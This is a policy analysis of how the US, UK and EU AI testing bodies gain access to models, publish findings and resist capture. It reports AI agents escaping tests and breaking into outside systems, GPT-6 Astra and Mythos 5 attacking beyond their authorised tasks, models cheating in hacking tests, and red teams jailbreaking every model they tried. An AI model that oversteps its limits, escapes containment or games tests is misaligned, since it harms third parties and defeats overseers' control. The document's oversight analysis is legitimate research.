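On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order gave the main task to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, rather than the testing centre. They were to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

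A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The centre would still test models and share its findings inside the government. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's report.

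But the centre soon resumed publishing reports on Chinese models. It released an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. It published one on Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the British institute on 23 July, and one on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only on 16 June, so the pause may not have delayed that report much.

The centre has gone much longer without publishing such a report on an American partner's model. NIST's list of the centre's publications, as of early December 2026, shows none devoted to a partner's model since a joint test with the British institute in late 2024. Meanwhile, the centre criticised DeepSeek's models in 2025 for their security and censorship, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In spring 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according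 to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. So the centre had no regular series of reports on American models for the White House to stop in June.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what the public misses. Testers gave models 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measured how far each model got towards exploiting them. They also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours.

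| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Browser weaknesses that the model turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The models in the right-hand column were much more capable attackers, and UK AISI and CAISI identify them as American for the network attack. They appear only as an unnamed group, so readers can't tell which American models did so well, though they learn a good deal about the weaker Chinese model. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which the public versions have on, so these figures overstate what an ordinary user could do.

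The centre sometimes names American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model's overall ability with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its skill at cyberattacks with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But these comparisons rank the American models without examining their faults.

There are innocent reasons for the difference. All of these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the centre can test them without their developers' help. An American company that gives the centre access to an unreleased model has trade secrets to protect, and might withdraw access if the centre embarrassed it. Secrecy could also keep useful information from criminals, though that reason applies to open-weight models as well, since users can get around their safeguards. An official could reply that criminals would learn little from a report on those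 models because they can already test them.

The centre's reports on Chinese models are also useful to American companies. Anthropic's researchers cited its finding that GLM-5.3 was very capable at cyberattacks in their own warning about the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The warning may well be right, but the centre has published no comparable report on Anthropic's safeguards.

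Even the centre's reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, complained to Lutnick that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. In its AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study both and publish "as appropriate".

The centre has continued to publish guidance on methods under its new name. Its latest documents cover how to prepare for incidents while training and testing models, and how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users. The second document is a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

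### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna wrote in one part of his letter that Fall had resigned and in another that the White House had ousted him. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

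In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

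Reporting to Cairncross could give testers more influence than they would have in a Commerce Department laboratory, because he attends the meeting where the decision is made. But he was reportedly one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. Testers who report to him may find it easier to get a warning heard in private but harder to make it public.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could restrict AI models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article about a Chinese rival, reports that the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to American citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

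The restrictions on Anthropic's models were export controls, which the Commerce Department imposes on goods and technology it considers sensitive. CAISI belongs to the same department, but Transformer found that it was only "peripherally involved" in either company's case. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

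Outsiders can't easily tell how much a confidential test influenced a private meeting. Fall held technical talks with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, so the centre's work may have mattered more than it appears. If Transformer is right, however, the government had evidence about the models but largely failed to use it when it restricted them. The restrictions may have been justified, but a government that decides this way could also leave a dangerous model unrestricted for equally poor reasons.

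The June order might eventually provide the missing connection. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that the government would have to work with companies on safeguards while keeping "leverage to slow or halt" a release. But the June order relies on voluntary access, which gives the government little of that leverage.

### The September pact

On 29 September Trump met the heads of several large technology companies and announced a Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities. Those at the meeting included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies promised to have internal controls that keep their models working as intended, to fix problems promptly, and to have outside auditors check the controls. The auditors would also check that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended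 ways".

Trump called his voluntary AI safety pact "morally binding", but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty in it for companies that break their commitments. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Trump also promised a board to oversee the safety of AI tools but did not name its members.

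A company that signed could therefore keep its promise without using CAISSI. The pact resembles Gujarat's old audit system, in which factories hired their own auditors, but even that system had fixed pollution limits and a regulator that received the audits. Zuckerberg said the pact's purpose was to assure Americans that they could trust the companies' technology. An audit could justify that trust if auditors were free to fail a company and tell the public. Without that freedom, the pact is more likely to produce false assurance.

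### Pressure from the companies and from the White House

Critics of the centre could blame two kinds of pressure for its troubles. The companies might have pushed for weaker oversight, or politicians might have interfered for reasons of their own. The evidence for each differs from one decision to the next:

| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | Evidence of company influence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Burns | White House | None reported; his link to an AI company seems to have counted against him |
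| Pausing public reports | White House officials, including Cairncross | None reported; OpenAI had asked for a stronger centre the week before |
| Asking for 30 days' access instead of 90 | Trump, by executive order | The change suited companies, but this does not show that they caused it |
| Restricting Mythos and Fable | Commerce Department, after a struggle among presidential advisers | Business leaders took part |
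| The September pact | Trump and the companies | Direct: the companies signed it |

The evidence suggests that the White House was responsible for the decisions that hurt the centre. Nobody has shown that a company asked for Burns's removal or the pause in publishing, so neither has been shown to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires the industry to have acted. The companies are more closely connected to the rules around the centre, such as the pact, but there is little evidence of what they asked for in private.

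OpenAI's support for the centre does not prove the company's good intentions, because a company might sincerely want skilled government testers and also prefer a tester without legal powers to a regulator that has them. Gizmodo notes that the administration has largely given the AI industry what it wants, so companies may not have needed to ask for it.

A White House that controls a testing centre can be lenient with firms it likes and harsh with those it doesn't, whereas a client-service culture tends to make an office lenient with every firm. The government restricted Anthropic's models after the company had quarrelled with the administration over their military use. The quarrel doesn't show that the restriction was unjustified, but it makes published test results more valuable, because outsiders could use them to check whether officials had treated similar models alike.

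Members of Congress from both parties have pushed for more openness, and some have drafted bills to give the centre a firmer legal basis and more money. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre publish its research again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna demanded to know why officials had blocked the reports. But Budd's main example of the centre's public work was its research on DeepSeek, and most of Khanna's questions were about Chinese models. The administration could therefore largely satisfy both men without publishing any reports on American companies' models.

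## The UK institute and the EU AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no more legal power over developers than the US testing centre, but it publishes more about American companies' models. In April 2026 it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos within a week of the model's announcement, whereas the American centre has issued no report devoted to a partner's model since 2024. The EU AI Office enforces a law, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers and fine them. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos to AISI for testing but not to the AI Office. The Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun, and it is unclear whether they would have helped it get access, because Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

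### From taskforce to security institute

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Araujo and colleagues put the institute's funding, as of 2024, at £100 million until 2030. That funding has since grown. Transformer estimated in July 2026 that the institute has almost six times the American centre's money, which would put its budget for the year at a little under $90 million.

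In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A minister told the House of Commons that the new name better reflected the priorities staff had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute would study the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work did not focus on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In 2023, however, the government had included bias among the harms to test for, so the institute's remit did become narrower, at least on paper. This change isn't necessarily easier on AI firms, since a finding about weapons or hacking is more likely to delay a release than a finding about bias.

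The change also suits the institute's close links to the security services. Transformer reported that its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A tester who finds something alarming can therefore get a warning to the top of government quickly, although the public may never hear of it.

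### What AISI finds and publishes

The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. As part of this work, testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, and record how long it takes to find one. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The safeguards had improved, but the testers still found a way past those of every system they tried.

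*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Some appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, including those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. This is good evidence that the tests find real problems, because a company gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own product. But the company decides what goes into the card, and it would be more informative to know how many of AISI's findings were still unfixed at release.

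The AI Security Institute also does research alongside companies. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants for alignment research under its Alignment Project. Partners including Anthropic helped bring the total funding to £27 million. The same week, the institute announced joint work with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Such projects help a government team keep up with the technology, but they also give it more to lose in a dispute with a company.

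So far this has not kept the AI Security Institute (AISI) from publishing awkward results. In May 2026 its testers reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how people could lose the ability to check what AI systems are doing.

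AISI has also been open about its own mistakes. In September the AI minister told Parliament about incidents in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such incidents.

In all of these publications, the institute leaves the hardest judgement, whether a particular model should be released, to someone else. A report that AI in general is getting better at hacking does not embarrass any particular company. The government described the institute's first trends report as "not intended to make policy recommendations". The joint report with the American centre on Kimi K3 did not name the American models that did so well at hacking. AISI has shown that it will publish unwelcome facts, but it has not yet told the public that a partner should keep a particular model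 off the market.

### If a company refuses

A company can also keep its model from AISI altogether. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, developers agreed to submit new models for testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a May 2024 report in which a committee of MPs said the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. According to Wired-Gov, the committee wanted the next government to name the companies that refused. The agreement had no penalty, so the committee could not ask for much more.

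AISI's access had improved a great deal by 2026, but its legal position had not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, calls the institute's work "invaluable" and lists ten gaps in British oversight of AI. Among other things, no one has a statutory power to obtain a model, verify a company's safety claims independently, or stop a release, and companies don't have to report serious incidents. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Oversight matters most in these disagreements.

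In October the government told companies that AISI was testing the latest models after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The statement did not explain the US government's role. But in June the United States had restricted two of Anthropic's models to American citizens, so a company might want to share a model with British testers but not be allowed to. AISI may therefore need the consent of both the company and the US government, and it has no legal power over either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that AISI's way of working, which depends on early access, had been under threat.

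In the same announcement, Narayan told the companies, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The minister could only request this, because no British official had the power to order it.

### The government's deals with AI companies

On 14 February 2025, the day it renamed the institute, the British government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using the company's models in public services. It signed agreements with OpenAI that July, on public services and investment in data centres, and with Google DeepMind that December, on scientific research and public services. All three are non-binding statements of intent. AISI tests all three companies' models, so the government now wants honest test results as well as help and money from the same firms.

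These two interests don't always conflict. Suppose a ministry plans to use a company's model on its benefits helpline, and AISI finds that a caller can trick the model into revealing other people's records. As a customer, the ministry has good reason to want the flaw fixed before the helpline opens, though the minister who announced the deal may still want the finding kept private. Investment is a greater worry, because a data centre brings the same jobs whether or not the company's models are safe. A minister who wants the data centre has a reason to keep the company happy and gains nothing by upsetting it.

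The government also increasingly relies on advanced AI for its own defence. Two pilot projects helped it find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office, and the government is extending the programme. If a supplier withdrew after a bad test report, the government could lose this protection as well as investment.

It is also unclear who in government would put safety first. Narayan is responsible for AI policy and holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. In the September statement, the minister told MPs that Britain should seize AI's economic opportunities before turning to its dangers. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee think Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance (testing and checking AI systems). Private British firms that sold those checks to developers would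 have the conflict of interest that the Grenfell inquiry found at the British Board of Agrément.

People also move between government and the AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs ARIA, a public research funding agency, and intended to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, who leads the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford does not run AISI, but the appointment shows how close the government's AI advisers are to the companies.

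This is milder than the dual mandate of the Minerals Management Service. AISI collects no money from selling AI, and nobody has instructed its testers to promote the industry. There is no reported case of a minister softening a test result to protect a deal, and AISI's publications since 2025 are evidence that the agreements have not silenced it. The risk lies more with the ministers who must decide whether to act on the results.

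### The law that has not arrived

Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before winning the 2024 election. The government began drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described media reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The second change would have made the testers somewhat more independent of the ministers making the deals. More than two years after the election, Britain still has no law on the safety of advanced AI.

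Some parliamentarians have become impatient. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, the joint committee on human rights called for an AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

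The government has turned to an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 12 October ministers said they would consider using it to deal with AI systems that escape human control, and would look at how companies could report serious incidents and near misses. Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed a clause giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

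If Parliament passes that clause, British testers will no longer depend entirely on invitations. But the power to inspect would not let them stop a release, and it would be difficult to use against a company with its offices, staff and computers in California. The government's main leverage would be over companies that want British customers, and it might hesitate to use it against a firm that runs public services for the government.

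### The AI Office's powers

The EU already has such a law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to assess and reduce the risks they pose. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes most of the steps available to it:

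- It can send a company a formal request for information, which the company must answer.
- If the company doesn't answer, it can send another request and then impose a fine.
- It can evaluate a model itself, or require the company to take particular measures.
- It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the rules.

The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Together these powers look much like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and the power to keep a model off the market may be the most important of them. A company with yearly sales of €20 billion risks a fine of at most €600 million. If releasing a model three months early would earn it €1 billion, it would still profit after paying the full fine, but not if the Commission took the model off the market for those three months.

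The year without enforcement showed that a legal duty can achieve little on its own. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their models' training data, but Euractiv found that many had published few details or none. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with the EU's copyright rules.

It also sent safety questions to some of the most advanced developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that not every developer received them because the Commission had already been in "very close dialogue" with some. Like AISI, the AI Office therefore begins with conversation, but the two differ in what they can do when conversation produces too little. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about AI agents that had hacked other organisations in the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,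 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. At Pike River, Poynter also received incomplete papers about the ignitions and could have demanded more, but he closed the matter.

The questions covered how developers secure their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The questions about evaluators could matter to AISI because the AI Office can make a company explain why it ignored AISI's advice, while AISI's own staff can't make the company respond to that advice.

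### A code drafted with the companies' help

The Act states its duties broadly, so the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write a more detailed Code of Practice for companies to follow. They published it in July 2025 after three drafts. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

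The developers had separate workshops with the experts because the developers knew best which tests were practical. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign on lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access and that the drafts became weaker. Their suspicion is reasonable, but under Carpenter and Moss's test they would also have to show that the companies caused the changes and that the changes harmed the public. A change that makes a rule easier to follow may only correct an unworkable draft.

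The companies' reactions are ambiguous evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted. The signatures could mean either that the code is reasonable or that it requires little that the companies don't already do.

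Signatories generally have to give the AI Office a report on a new model's risks by the time they release the model. When a company cooperates, AISI can test its model before release. So even when a law guarantees access, it may come too late to prevent a dangerous release.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The incidents of summer 2026 have turned this into a legal dispute. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also broken into the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

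On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission has any authority over what happened. A separate exemption covers models that exist solely for scientific research, but a model that a company means to sell is unlikely to qualify.

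Whether the AI Act covers an incident can depend on when the model enters service. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, lets its own engineers use it in their daily work from April, and starts selling it in July. In May, during a test, the model breaks into another company's network. If the Act applies only from the first sale, it does not cover the break-in. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) supports an earlier date, because a general-purpose model comes under the Act once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even if only for internal use. On that reading, the Act applied from April. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

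The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and that an agent that breaks into a real company has left the laboratory. But that phrase refers to tests that a developer chooses to run in the outside world, and neither company meant its agents to go there. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could also count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

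Virkkunen insists that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Herbosch is less confident, arguing in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require companies to report future ones. If the Commission's interpretation of the law fails, its powers will begin only after the worst accidents of 2026. The AI Office would then need a developer's consent to examine a model during testing, as AISI does.

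### The three bodies compared

The AI Office also has to promote the development and use of AI in Europe, and the European Commission's *AI Act* says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". This promotional role gives the Office more reason to be lenient with a European company such as Mistral than with OpenAI, but most of the leading developers it oversees are American.

| | US testing centre | AISI (UK) | EU AI Office |
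|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None of its own | None; the government has proposed powers to inspect and test | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models, and impose fines |
| Source of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Law, but possibly not before a model's release or internal use |
| Right to publish | Not guaranteed; White House officials reportedly paused its reports in June 2026 | Not guaranteed by law, but it publishes often | Yes, within limits that protect trade secrets |
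| Parent department | Commerce Department, through NIST | Answers to the AI minister, who sits in the Cabinet Office and the business department | European Commission |
| Duty to promote industry | Yes, including resisting "unnecessary" foreign regulation | None of its own, but its minister also promotes AI | Yes, alongside enforcement |

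## Does the lesson of Pike River carry over to AI institutes?

The inspectors at Pike River could enter the mine without the company's permission and had the power to stop work there, yet they relied on its goodwill. AISI and the American testing centre have neither power over an unreleased AI model. It is tempting to conclude that they must be weaker overseers still, but that takes an argument, and the argument could fail in several places:

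1. An institute can test a model before its release only if the company agrees.
2. Because it needs that agreement, the institute is slower to look for bad findings, to report them, or to press the company to act on them.
3. Governments and the public take the institute's involvement as a sign that the model is safe.
4. So the partnership can leave them knowing less about the danger than they think they know.

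People can learn a little from a weak test and still trust it too much, so the conclusion does not imply that they would be better informed without the partnership.

### Whose consent does an institute need?

Premise 1, that access depends on consent, is easy to establish for Britain and the United States. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the rules on access to the most advanced models as fragmented, with AI companies deciding case by case who gets what access. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that companies can withdraw AISI's access at any time, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access. If AISI publishes nothing about a new model, an outsider can't tell whether it found no problem, found one and kept it private, or never received the model.

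An institute needs a company's consent to test a commercial model without its safeguards, or before it is on sale to everyone, including criminals. Without consent, an institute can still buy access to models that are on sale, and both institutes have tested Chinese models that anyone can download. But Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public in April, so the institutes could not have bought access to it. Even a company that cooperates may not disclose everything. AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models, according to The Star.

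Sometimes the company's consent isn't enough to secure access. Oxford researchers told MPs in July 2026 that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). A Commons committee warned the next day that the country might not be able to count even on its allies. The inspection powers that the British government has proposed could make access less dependent on a company's consent, but they would be hard to use against an American company whose own government objected.

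### Looking, reporting and pressing

Premise 2, that dependence makes an institute timid, covers three activities, and the evidence is different for each.

AISI looks for problems. Xander Davies leads a red team there, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. The Star reported that his team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and that the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

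The AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes findings unfavourable to its partners. In July 2026 it announced that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a similar attack during one of AISI's tests. AISI had announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May and a closer one with Google DeepMind the previous December, so its partnerships had not stopped it from publishing such findings.

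AISI's report on the test involving Mythos 5 embarrassed the institute as well. On 28 July the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took some. An institute that put good relations with AI firms first would have been tempted not to name the models.

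There is much less evidence about whether AISI presses companies to act. The most useful case is GPT-6 Astra. AISI's testers gave the model hard security exercises in a simulated setting where it appeared to have internet access. When the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, it attacked software projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%). When the instructions forbade internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* found that OpenAI described this result in the model's system card but left it out of the launch announcement. The announcement instead gave one of OpenAI's own results, in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target.

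OpenAI disclosed the finding and released the model anyway. Releasing it may have been reasonable, since clear instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour in AISI's test. But the public doesn't know whether AISI asked OpenAI to delay the release or fix the model, or how OpenAI replied.

Poynter's failure over Pike River's second exit was also a failure to press the company. He raised the issue several times without issuing a notice. AISI's publications are good evidence that it isn't slow to look for problems or report them, but they are weak evidence of whether it presses companies.

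### Do companies want to know?

A company has good reason to want testers to find its flaws before criminals do. Davies said companies try to fix what his team reports and "actually strengthen their system with us". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

But a company may want to know about a flaw and still not want to tell the public or delay a launch. Suppose testers find two problems. Fixing the first means repairing a filter, which costs $50,000. Fixing the second means a month's delay, which costs $50 million. The company will thank the testers for finding the first and may describe it in a blog post. It will also want to hear about the second, but privately, and the expense will give it a strong reason to argue that the testers are wrong. Pike River Coal likewise asked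 for and got technical help from its inspectors.

This objection therefore works well only for cheap repairs. An institute and the firms it oversees could spend years on these, grateful to each other, before anyone learned how the institute would handle an expensive one.

### Can anyone capture a body without powers?

Companies might seem to have no reason to capture an institute that cannot fine them or stop a release. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes leave regulation to other agencies. The institutes would then be better able to collaborate with companies, and could concentrate on the science of testing and advise regulators about risks and remedies.

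Separating testing from enforcement could protect both. If testers could also punish a company, its lawyers would want to approve every file before the testers saw it. A separate enforcer could fine the company without worrying about losing access to next year's model.

However, a body without powers can still offer two things that a company may want, its endorsement and its silence. The British Board of Agrément could not stop anyone from building a tower, yet the Grenfell inquiry found that it accommodated manufacturers who wanted its certificates. AISI doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, so it lacks the commercial motive that the inquiry blamed. But it still needs access to their models, and its silence about an expensive problem would save a company the cost of a delay.

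Separating testing from enforcement also makes it hard to decide how much the testers should share. If they pass everything they learn to the enforcer, companies will treat them as enforcers and go back to involving lawyers, but if they pass on nothing, the enforcer has to act without the best evidence. The US government seems to have come close to this in June, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models and largely bypassed its own testers. The companies and both agencies would need to know in advance which findings the testers must hand over.

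The biggest weakness of the argument in Britain is that the country has no separate enforcer. According to MLex's summary, the Ada Lovelace Institute said in July that AISI was "disconnected from regulatory action", which left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. Separation is a good reason for AISI not to issue fines, but it doesn't justify leaving every other body without that power.

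Araujo and colleagues also report a concern that voluntary cooperation may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. If it does, a country that sets up a testing body first may never create a regulator with enforcement powers. British MPs have so far kept their appetite for regulation, praising AISI's work while listing the powers that the country lacks.

There is also a case for combining the two jobs. Officials who test models would probably write more sensible rules for them, and Araujo and colleagues think outside experts might find it easier to take part. The EU AI Office does both, but it has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to tell whether companies share less information with a body that does both.

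### Pressure from politicians

Another objection is that politicians put more pressure on the institutes than companies do. This is largely true of the United States, where the White House was behind the decisions that hurt the centre. In June Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry", according to ABC News, while others thought the move might bring the centre more prominence and money.

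Politicians have also pushed for more openness, though not always for reasons that would support publishing unfavourable findings. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, argued that publishing more of the centre's research would strengthen America's "AI competitive ecosystem" for developers of models and tests. That is a good reason to publish better testing methods, but a weaker one to publish a finding that would make an American developer lose its lead.

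The comparison with Pike River still holds when the pressure on the institutes is political, because the mine inspectors' own department also held them back more than the company did. An American tester who hesitates because of the White House is in much the same position as Poynter. Premise 2 should therefore cover dependence on a political superior as well as on a company.

### What would show that an institute had softened a finding?

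The most convincing evidence would be two versions of the same report, the second milder than the first, and a message from a company or an official asking for the change. Without these, the original test logs might still show more danger than the published summary. Staff testimony would also help, particularly if several people described the same change.

An edit made at a company's request would be weak evidence that an institute had softened a finding. Companies can reasonably ask an institute to correct a mistake or remove details that would help a criminal. Journalists withhold such details too. The reporters who watched AISI's red team get instructions for making a biological weapon from a chatbot agreed not to name the chatbot. An edit softens a finding only if it leads readers to think the danger is lower than the tests suggest.

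Independent laboratories could also look for signs of dependence without seeing any documents, by repeating an institute's tests as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. If they kept finding serious flaws that the institute had missed in its partners' models, but hardly any that it had missed in other companies' models, dependence would be a likely explanation. They would have to allow for some models being harder to test than others.

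As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of AISI or the American centre weakening a finding to please a company. The nearest case in the United States is the reported order in June to pause public reports, but that order came from politicians and involved withholding reports, not weakening their findings. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a more favourable picture than AISI's tests did, but that was OpenAI's choice, and AISI published its own account.

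The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because outsiders see so little. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. The US administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom of information lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

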